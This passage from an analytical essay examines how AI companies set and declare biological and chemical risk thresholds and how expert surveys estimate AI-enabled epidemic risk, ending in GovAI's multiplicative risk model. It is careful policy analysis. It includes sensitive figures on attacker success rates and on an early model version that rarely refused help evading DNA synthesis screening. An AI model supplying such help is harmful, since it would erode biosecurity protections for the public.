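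The threshold also depends on whom the AI helps. OpenAI's threshold concerns "novices" with a basic relevant technical background. Meta's trial of its Llama 3 model separated people with no formal training from people with some training and practical experience, and found no significant uplift for either group. A result for people without training doesn't show whether AI would help biology graduates. Fortune (2025) blurred this distinction in June 2025 when it wrote that OpenAI's next models might enable people "with no scientific background" to create dangerous agents. An AI would have to be much more capable to do that than to help the novices in OpenAI's threshold.

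Several companies promise to act if a trial shows "material" uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such promises, found that one company didn't specify how much uplift was material, and recommended giving a number. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tries to turn these promises into measurable criteria for who may take part, which threats the trial covers and how to judge the model's help. It interprets "material" as statistically significant and of meaningful size, though someone still has to decide what size is meaningful. Significance depends heavily on the number of participants, since a large trial can detect a trivial effect and a small one can miss a dangerous effect.

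### What the companies declare

The easiest threshold to use in a forecast is a company's own announcement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them "to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could manage otherwise, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or novel agent from start to finish without human help.

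OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, repeats these definitions as its Tiers 2 and 3. Minor help to experts falls in Tier 1, the lowest.

In 2025 Anthropic called its corresponding levels CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, and it required AI Safety Level 3 or 4 (ASL-3 or ASL-4) protections for models that reached them. It now uses CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under its 2025 framework, a model reached the CBRN level if it could help people with low or medium resources in ways that would add severe harm in scenarios the company had worked out beforehand.

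None of this wording includes a test score. OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a level. If a model reaches that score, an internal safety group can ask for more evidence, such as attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The group then makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" and advises the company's leaders, who can reject the advice.

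The main declarations on biology and chemistry since April 2025 are these:

| Date | Company and model | Declaration | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Below High | Could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat; help to novices fell short |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Released with ASL-3 protections | Anthropic could not rule out the need for them |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Precaution |
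| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning for the CBRN level | Test results |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Treated as High | Precaution |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-6 | High | Above the indicative threshold on three of four tests |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High | OpenAI determined that both models meet the threshold |

### "Cannot rule out"

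Most of the 2025 declarations were precautionary. Anthropic wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible for Claude Opus 4", and that it needed to study the model further. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm. OpenAI has since said that its general practice has been to treat models as crossing a threshold when "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

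The practice follows from how the tests work. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work can't coach a novice through it, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score proves much less because a model may know the answers and still be a poor coach. As models improve, they pass one test after another, until the company has no reassuring result left and applies the safeguards. The date of a declaration therefore shows when the company could no longer be confident that the model was safe. A more cautious company would have declared the same model dangerous earlier, and one that required proof of danger might not have declared it yet.

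OpenAI's cyber ratings show how the two standards can produce different dates for one model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its model Astra. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that after more tests it believed the model met the threshold. The answer to a question about whether an OpenAI model would reach Critical in cyber by the end of August would have depended on which statement counted. In biology the gap may be much longer. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High as a precaution in August 2025, and in November 2026 it said that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the threshold. The firmer wording could reflect better evidence, or OpenAI may have stopped spelling out its doubts.

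Ånestrand lists a forecasting question on whether Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025. Forecasters still put the probability at 37% months after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. They most likely doubted whether protections adopted as a precaution made Opus 4 an "ASL-3 system".

### Faults in the definitions

Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" are open to very different readings. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected that High in the 2025 framework could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or enabling all of them. If a million people have the required background, the number of potential attackers could be a hundred or a million. "Known biological or chemical threats" is also broad, since it covers both ricin and a contagious virus. OpenAI also uses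 its biology tests as indicators for chemistry, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A High rating is therefore weak evidence that a model can help with a nerve agent.

A definition of uplift also needs a baseline. OpenAI's 2021 baseline has the advantage of staying fixed, but a model can qualify as High without adding anything to what free models already offer. The framework that leaves "material uplift" undefined compares models with "other publicly available research or tools", which improve every year. If those include other AI models, each release raises the bar for the next, and a series of models could make novices far more capable without any single model crossing the threshold.

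Safeguards make a large difference to scores. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for biologists, has the same weights (learned parameters) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it scored 78.3% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. OpenAI then counts every refusal as a correct answer, in case the model knew the answer and withheld it, which raises Rosalind's score to 85.0%. Rosalind therefore passes the indicative threshold for High, which is 80%, only if refusals count as correct. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores.

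Counting refusals as correct makes sense if the aim is to avoid underestimating a model that someone might trick into answering, but it is less useful for estimating what an ordinary user can get from the public version. SecureBio therefore tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. An early version without the separate filters that block dangerous biology refused only 2% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused all of them from the start. Whether "GPT-6.2 Astra can help evade screening" is true therefore depends on the version.

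Smaller details of a test also affect scores. OpenAI corrected a GPT-6 Astra result on another SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because that model could search the web and the models it was compared with could not. The error was almost as large as the improvement from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 on the virology test.

Companies also change their frameworks while forecasts are open. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the ratings "low" and "medium" and moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the category they had shared with biology and chemistry. The Metaculus question about a High rating for "CBRN" used the old category. It stands at 65% in Ånestrand's post, although OpenAI had by then treated two products as High for biology and chemistry. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026) reported another rewrite, after Astra had come close to the Critical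 level for cyber. A forecast about "Critical" made in 2025 may therefore be resolved under a definition written later.

Ability also rises gradually. SecureBio found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in GPT-6.2 Astra. A graph of ability over time describes this pattern better than a single date. OpenAI's High label covers every model from GPT-5, which OpenAI could not show to be dangerous, to the last model below Critical, so forecasters cannot use it to tell how risk changes within that range.

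### The case for having thresholds

Companies need to set a threshold because AI abilities improve gradually, with no obvious point at which to act. A developer can always argue that three more points on a virology test hardly matter. Once OpenAI rates a model High, its framework requires safeguards against misuse before release and tighter security against theft. If the rating is Critical, the company must stop development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

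These rules can be burdensome. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced as Astra approached the Critical level for cyber adds about 20% to the computing Astra needs. In biology, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations it has approved, and customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before using them to guide experiments.

AI companies can loosen rules they set for themselves. OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI rewrote the framework in 2026, having said in 2025 that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical. A threshold that a company can revise as its model approaches it is weaker than a legal limit,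 but it is better than no threshold because the company has to make the change in public and explain it.

"Cannot rule out" is the right standard for safety, because proof that a model helps novices build weapons might come only after a novice has built one. But it is a poor standard for measuring what a model can do, because the result depends on how good the tests are and how cautious the people interpreting them are.

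### Ånestrand's timeline

In 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Ånestrand wrote one of the few forecasts that give separate dates for several abilities. He defined "basic" support as helping people acquire and use existing biological weapons, and "advanced" support as helping them develop new ones. His median dates for basic support were the time of writing for experts and late 2025 for novices. For advanced support, they were late 2026 for experts and early 2028 for novices.

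His judgement about basic support to experts concerned the present, and most of his indicators for it can be checked. AI had outscored virologists on troubleshooting, and OpenAI had reported that o3 could help experts with the "operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". His other indicator was that biologists routinely use AI to speed up their work. They do, but so do people in most professions, so this is little evidence about weapons. The indicators also fall short of the definition, which requires AI to improve a terrorist group's odds of success, because nobody has measured that effect.

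Whether Ånestrand's forecast of late 2025 for the novice threshold was right depends on the criterion. He equated the threshold with OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CBRN-3 levels. OpenAI's precautionary High rating in July 2025 would make the forecast late, but he wrote after that rating, so he evidently did not count precautionary ones. If only a firm rating counts, the November 2026 rating of GPT-6.2 is clear enough, and his date was too early unless an earlier model also deserved one. He also suggested FRI's scenario as a sign, in which 10% of non-experts synthesise influenza with AI's help. The forecast is still open by that criterion, which is by far the most precise, and a trial could settle whether any given model meets it.

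Advanced support to experts was forecast for late 2026. Ånestrand's main indicator was an announcement by a leading company, and OpenAI has made none for biology. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate tests for High and Critical, and the company settled on High. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating but was "not so confident that they don't". Anthropic admitted in September that it could no longer give its earlier assurance about sophisticated users, which suggests that AI is close enough to this level for people to dispute whether it has been reached.

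The companies' definitions don't quite match each other here, either. OpenAI's Critical threshold can apply to a model that helps a single expert. Anthropic's CBRN-4, as Ånestrand quotes it, concerned state programmes with moderate resources and their own expert teams. A model that transformed a lone virologist's work but added little to a state laboratory's would cross only OpenAI's threshold.

His other indicator for this step, credible reports of biological discoveries that AI made possible, is too broad to show that the step has been reached, because a discovery about soil bacteria would count. Better tests are appearing, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In the other, it modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Both tests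 are exploratory, and neither has an agreed score that would show the model could make an expert's work on weapons much easier.

Ånestrand had little direct evidence, so he based the late-2026 date partly on AI's programming ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. He expected that length to reach eight hours by about April 2026. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about twelve hours, so AI was slightly ahead of his schedule. This is the clearest result in the timeline, but he called such measures "at best very weak proxies" for biology.

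He did not expect AI to give novices advanced support until 2028, and he tied that ability to the arrival of AI that matches humans in general. He explained the ability by imagining a virologist guiding a few people with undergraduate biology degrees through new research entirely by phone, email and video call. He gave no test for it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for it. The closest is the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about a model that runs the laboratory itself, but such a model might not need novices at all.

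## Asking for a date, a yearly risk or a conditional risk

A forecaster can sensibly predict when AI will gain an ability, because AI keeps improving and will probably reach each level eventually. But an attack that kills 100,000 people may never happen, so the most detailed surveys ask for its chance in a particular year, or its chance in that year if AI has a certain ability. A date can make a serious risk look negligible, though most people would still rather know when the attack will come.

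### From a yearly risk to a date

Suppose that the median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* was right about the 0.3% chance of an epidemic in 2028, and that the chance is the same every year. Each year then has a 99.7% chance of passing without an epidemic. The chance of ten such years in a row is 0.997^10, or about 97%, which leaves about a 3% chance of at least one epidemic in a decade. That chance reaches 50% after about 230 years. The table shows the same calculations for 1.5% a year, the median expert's estimate if AI became much better at virology.

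| Yearly risk | Chance within ten years | Years until the chance reaches 10% | Years until it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 35 | 231 |
| 1.5% | 14% | 7 | 46 |

A forecaster in 2026 who put the risk at 0.3% a year would give a median date of about 2257. A minister who heard that date would probably give the risk low priority. But a 0.3% yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths means an average of at least 300 deaths a year (at least 1,500 if the chance is 1.5%), and governments regulate many hazards that kill fewer people.

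The 230-year wait is also correct only if the risk stays constant while AI changes, which hardly anyone believes. If the risk started at 0.3% a year and doubled every five years, the chance that an epidemic had happened would reach 50% after about 25 years. A forecaster who expected this doubling and one who expected a constant risk would agree about next year, but their median dates would be two centuries apart. A median date for a rare event therefore depends mostly on guesses about distant decades, which matter little for what a government should do now. Some forecasters could not give a median date because they think the event will probably never happen.

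Dates work better for events that most people expect fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its LEAP panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The first and last dates are six years apart, so the middle one is informative. For an epidemic with a constant 0.3% chance of occurring each year, the 25% and 75% dates would be 96 and 461 years away.

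For a rare event, a yearly risk is more useful than a date, as Astral Codex Ten's *Top Forecasters On The Plague* illustrates. A technician at a Siberian laboratory died in October 2026, reportedly of plague. Sentinel, a team of tournament-winning forecasters, gave a 0.7% chance that plague would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide in the next twelve months, with a range of 0.1% to 2.0%. At a constant 0.7% a year, the median date would be about a century away, which would not help anyone judge how much to worry about the Siberian case. Plague kills people every year, so the forecasters could start from past counts, which reached at most 79 recorded deaths a year between 2019 and 2025. No such counts exist for engineered epidemics, so estimates of that risk should vary more.

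### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its survey from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. The 46 specialists included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of the main workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. About a quarter had expertise in biosecurity but not in laboratory biology, and 17% had expertise in laboratory biology but not in biosecurity. The specialists were well qualified, but people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity have probably thought about the danger more than most biologists have, and may rate it higher. FRI invited the 22 superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

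After giving a baseline estimate, the participants considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a specified ability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In others, it did well on long written questions about biological threats, or enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

The virology scenario produced the rise to 1.5%. Several of the other abilities led to similar increases, and the superforecasters' results resembled the experts'.

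Most participants also predicted that AI would reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. For the virology test, most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team on that test by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. AI had probably also reached the survey's threshold for the long written questions. The forecasters did not know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, was testing AI systems on virology.

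Most of the panel was therefore wrong by at least five years about something that happened within months. The 1.5% could still be right, because a virologist may know little about how fast AI improves and still be a good judge of what a terrorist could do with a machine that solves laboratory problems. FRI asked about the date and the risk separately, which kept the mistake about dates out of the risk estimate. If it had asked only for the risk in 2028, each answer would have mixed a guess about AI with a judgement about weapons, and nobody could have told which part was wrong.

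FRI used the same method to estimate what safeguards might achieve. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The experts then estimated the risk if leading models also had to be proprietary and have safeguards against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), and if major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4%. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase due to AI. Over ten years at constant risk, they would reduce the chance of an epidemic from 12% to 4%.

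This is the survey's most encouraging result, but the estimate of 0.4% assumes that the laws exist and that companies obey them. Because it covers both measures together, an official cannot use it to judge what a screening law would achieve by itself or with patchy enforcement. Also, if open-weight models stay only about six months behind closed ones, a rule that covers only the leading models will not keep the ability out of freely available ones for long.

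### What the fivefold increase means

TIME reported the study in July 2025 under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely". Its reasoning was that the experts had put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, and AI had passed it.

A conditional forecast is an answer to the question "if you learned that this was true, how likely would you think that was?" Each forecaster's conditional estimates have to fit with the baseline. If *p* is the chance that AI passes the test by early 2026, then:

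baseline risk = *p* × (risk if AI passes) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it does not)

If the baseline risk is 0.3% and the risk if AI passes is 1.5%, then *p*, the probability that AI passes, can be at most 20%. Any higher value would make the risk if AI does not pass negative. A consistent forecaster who gave both median answers must therefore have thought an early pass unlikely, as most of the panel did. To imagine an early pass, these forecasters had to imagine AI advancing much faster than they expected.

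Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI advances quickly. She puts the yearly risk at 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it does not, and she is sure that AI will pass the virology test only if it advances quickly. Her baseline is then 0.3% and her estimate if AI passes is 1.5%, which match the survey's medians. Yet she may believe that chatbots' laboratory advice is useless to terrorists, and that all the danger comes from specialised biological models, which also improve when AI advances quickly. She would then see a pass as evidence of danger but not a cause of it, so she would not lower her estimate if a company trained its chatbot to fail the test.

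Nobody knows how many of the experts reasoned like this. Enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza virus is a far more dangerous ability than doing well on a written test, yet the median forecast was 1.25% for the influenza scenario and 1.5% for the test. With 46 experts, that difference may be noise. But if they had been judging how much each ability would help an attacker, their median for the influenza scenario should have been much higher. They may have treated each scenario mainly as news that AI was more advanced than they had thought.

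When AI passes a test years earlier than a forecaster expected, it may be more capable than she thought, which would support the 1.5%. But the test may instead have been easier for AI than she assumed, and a poorer guide to how much AI can help a novice in a laboratory. In that case her forecast should be lower than 1.5%, even though the condition she was asked about has been met.

A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) suggests that the risk estimate did not simply rise to 1.5%. FRI surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists after August 2025, when SecureBio's virology result was already public. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, for a slightly more broadly defined event. These were not the same people, and some may not have known about the result, but anyone who knew about it and agreed with the first panel should have given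 an answer closer to 1.5%. Asking the original experts again would be a better test, and FRI planned to do so, according to TIME.

Experts gave the 1.5% yearly risk for a hypothetical world, and the later panel did not give that figure for the real world, so it is wrong to cite it as experts' current estimate of the yearly risk.

The conditional estimate can also understate AI's effect if experts assumed that governments would respond to an early pass with tighter rules. The estimate for safeguards can likewise understate their effect. Governments might make screening compulsory only after a frightening incident, and experts who imagined such an incident would have been estimating the risk in a more dangerous world than the present one.

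In LEAP, FRI made the forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, and the median estimates were 1% and 5%. FRI says the comparison only "partially" identifies the extra risk from rapid progress. The panellists did explain the increase causally, saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

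### Other panels in 2026

LEAP also covered a much more likely kind of harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the general public. FRI then asked when the event would happen, assuming it did. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031.

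The even odds by 2035 apply only if the event happens by 2050, which the median expert considered 62% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 31% chance by 2035 (half of 62%), rather than 50%, and a 16% chance by 2031 (a quarter of 62%). These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the products. If the chance kept rising at that pace, it would reach 50% in the early 2040s.

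A yearly risk of about 4% would roughly produce all these figures. That is more than ten times the 0.3% for an epidemic, but the two numbers describe different risks. The LEAP panel did not rank deliberate weaponisation among the leading causes. If, for illustration, it accounted for a fifth of the 31%, the chance by 2035 would be about 6%, and that would still cover every kind of weapon.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts spread their probabilities across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The average fell to 12% when they assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic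 and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The description of these efforts was deliberately short, and the paper acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

A 21% risk spread evenly over five years is nearly 5% a year. The method may have raised this estimate, because a person with no idea how to divide a probability among five levels might give each 20%, which is very close to the average for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with the extra efforts. If the 18 risks that reached 10% without those efforts were independent, the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. The study warns against combining the figures like this, because the panel was not asked about joint probability and the risks are probably linked. It also says the figures summarise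 what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) left out these qualifications when it reported the number, and said that "the experts aren't hedging". It gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons. The word "another" could lead readers to add the two, although the categories overlap. Axios attributed the estimates to 272 researchers, but each expert estimated the likelihood only of risks within their own expertise, so fewer people were behind each number. The article also warned about AI's growing understanding of human "biological vulnerabilities", but the weapons figure covers cyberattacks as well.

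The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 people from a different community between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. Respondents warned that AI is lowering the barrier to misuse of chemical and biological weapons faster than defences can improve. Two of the report's four authors work at FRI, so this survey is not fully independent of the others.

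The figures on biological weapons come from Mauro's (2026) write-up of the launch event, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development and 33% thought it would within two to three years. The shares add up to 103%, so either one is wrong or some respondents chose both answers.

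The 70% figure is a share of respondents, not the probability of an event. Someone who thinks AI has raised a yearly risk from 0.10% to 0.12% could agree that the increase is meaningful, and so could someone who thinks the risk has risen tenfold. The result shows that concern is widespread in this community, but a government could not use it to estimate how many deaths to expect.

### Why the answers differ

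| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer | Yearly equivalent at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in biology and biosecurity | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% for 2028 (median) | 0.3% |
| AI experts on the LEAP panel | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by the end of 2050 (median) | About 4% |
| AI experts in the Delphi study | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% by late 2030 (average) | Nearly 5% |
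| US national security practitioners | Whether AI already meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons development | 70% say yes | None |

Most of the gap between the first two rows arises because they cover different events. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is far rarer than a cyberattack or an infrastructure failure that does great damage, so a panel could believe both numbers without contradicting itself.

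The gap between LEAP and the Delphi study is harder to explain by differences in the event being forecast. Both use a financial threshold of $100 billion, but LEAP sets its death threshold at only 50 and includes AI-driven events of every kind, whereas the Delphi figure has a threshold of a million deaths and covers only weapons and cyberattacks. The LEAP event should therefore be more likely, yet the LEAP experts' answers imply a probability of about 16% by 2031, while the Delphi experts gave the narrower category 21% by late 2030.

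One possible explanation is that the Delphi study also counts intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Another is that some of its experts added up losses over the five years rather than considering a single event. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median LEAP expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progressed slowly, so the total for 2026 to 2030 would be well over $100 billion. Only part of that would be due to AI, but an expert who counted this way could reach the threshold without any dramatic attack.

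Estimates also depend on how a study combines answers. LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi study reports averages, which can be much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, 21% would be consistent with 2.1%, though a government would respond very differently to those two numbers.

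Forecasts also vary with who makes them, but not in a consistent direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The gap was smallest for natural pathogens, with medians of 1% and 0.85%, perhaps because both groups could use the long historical record of natural epidemics. In the 2025 survey the two groups gave similar answers, and in LEAP the superforecasters were more pessimistic. A reader therefore cannot correct a forecast by assuming that superforecasters always give lower estimates than specialists.

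Hopkins was surprised by how much the security practitioners agreed, and said she found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The practitioners may know more about what attackers want, while the biologists know more about what can go wrong in a laboratory. The risk depends on both, so neither group is the obvious one to trust.

### What a median hides

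In FRI's later survey, the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, but at least a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% (one in 20,000) or lower, and at least a quarter put it at 1% or higher. If the yearly risk stayed the same for ten years, the lower figure would give a 0.05% chance of an epidemic and the higher one nearly 10%.

For rare events, the ratio between two forecasts is a better measure of disagreement than the difference, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the risk. The top of FRI's range, 1% a year, is only about one percentage point above the bottom, 0.005%, but it is two hundred times as high. With a threshold of 100,000 deaths, the forecaster at the bottom would expect at least five deaths a year and the one at the top at least 1,000. When the Institute for Security and Technology asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years,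 the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, a gap of 60 percentage points but only a fivefold ratio.

The median can also be a number that few people believe. The practitioners' median for loss of control was 33%, but their answers clustered at both extremes. Reporting only the median would suggest that most were moderately worried, when many were either fairly relaxed or very worried.

TIME described the 0.3% and 1.5% from the 2025 survey as the answers of the "average" respondent, but they were medians. In the later survey, the average was higher than the median of 0.3%. A quarter of the answers were at least 1% and another quarter were between 0.3% and 1%, so the average was at least about 0.33%. If the top quarter averaged 5%, the overall average would be at least 1.3%.

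The median is a better guide than the average to what a typical forecaster thinks. But a government that gives every forecaster equal weight and wants to know how many deaths to expect needs the average, because the people who gave high answers might be right. FRI's published quartiles allow a rough check that the median alone does not.

Disagreement about the risk makes dates even less useful. Suppose a government trusts two advisers equally, and one puts the risk of an attack at 1% a year and the other at 0.005%. Its estimate for next year is the average, about 0.5%. If the risk were known to be 0.5% every year, the median wait would be about 140 years. For this government it is about 390 years, because every decade without an attack makes the second adviser more likely to be right. The median date is 250 years later, although the risk for next year is the same.

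## From an AI ability to a yearly risk: GovAI's model

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2025 survey gave each yearly risk as a single judgement. Righetti's GovAI report instead estimates six quantities separately and multiplies them to get the risk. Anyone who disagrees with one of the six estimates can replace it and see how the estimated risk changes.

### The six quantities

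The model covers lone attackers who make a virus and start an epidemic. For each type of attacker, the formula is:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- **A (actors)** is the number of people who have a given level of education and could afford the equipment.
- **L (laboratory success)** is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them.
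- **O (operational success)** is the share of those people who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.
- **R (radicalisation)** is the chance that such a person would, in a given year, put at least a month's work into causing an epidemic.
- **E (escalation)** is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.
- **D (damage)** is the number of deaths if it does.

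A × L × O × R is the expected number of attacks per year. Multiplying it by E gives the yearly risk of an epidemic, and multiplying again by D gives the expected deaths. Righetti adds the results for three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money.

### Where the estimates come from

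Righetti rates the evidence as good for the number of people and the size of epidemics. To estimate the number of people (A), he started from American degree statistics, reduced the count of older graduates because their skills may be out of date, removed people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the world. He based his estimate of 2.5 million deaths (D) on studies of natural epidemics.

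The chance of laboratory success (L) is much less certain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses. Success also depends on how long people keep trying, which he estimated by looking at terrorist plots and comparing them with diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. About half of people seem to give up each time the required effort doubles, so of those who put in a month, about a third would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. Combining these rates with the answers in FRI's survey gave success rates of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. An earlier study by Rose and colleagues, which drew on 12 experts, had put highly skilled individuals at 55–75% and novices at 0–5%. Righetti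 chose 20% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates.

For operational success (O), he relied on reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events. Individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 recorded attempts to obtain a biological weapon. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while five of 23 sophisticated heists failed. From these cases, he estimated that an ordinary novice would have about a 20% chance of success. He raised this figure because anyone who has already managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable. The report gives the raised figure inconsistently, as 50% in its text and as 26% or 33% in its tables.

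To estimate intent (R), Righetti looked for similar behaviour. Rose Hadshar, who compiled a database of cases for the report, found about two STEM graduates in thirty years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Righetti converted this to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He compared it with attempts by Americans to assassinate their president, which have occurred at nearly 0.1 per million a year, and chose a rate between the two, 0.03, for STEM graduates. He gave PhDs ten times the STEM graduates' rate, partly because they are more likely to think of using a virus and to expect to succeed, and gave everyone else a third of the STEM graduates' rate.

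The chance of escalation (E) is the hardest to check, because he withholds some of his reasons to avoid helping attackers. He gives a 40% chance that any known virus design could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds to 20%.

### Redoing the calculation

Righetti's main AI scenario, "AI Lab & Ops Coach", has two conditions. AI counts as a Lab Coach if a randomised trial finds that it raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. It counts as an Ops Coach if STEM graduates who use it write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 RAND study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

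O is probably the share of people who get through, although the report's summary table labels it "% would still be caught or stopped". The chapter on O calls it a success rate and gives PhDs a higher value than others (67% against 33%) because they find it easier to look legitimate. The arithmetic also supports this reading. Before AI crosses the thresholds, both readings give a risk of about 0.17% a year. Afterwards, reading O as the share who get through gives 1.4%, which is closer to the report's own figure than the 2.4% from the other reading, which is more than twice that figure.

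The table uses the rounded inputs from the report's summary. Where a cell has two numbers, the second applies after AI has crossed both thresholds.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
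| Would try in a given year (R), per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks a year (A × L × O × R) | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.044 | 0.001 → 0.013 |

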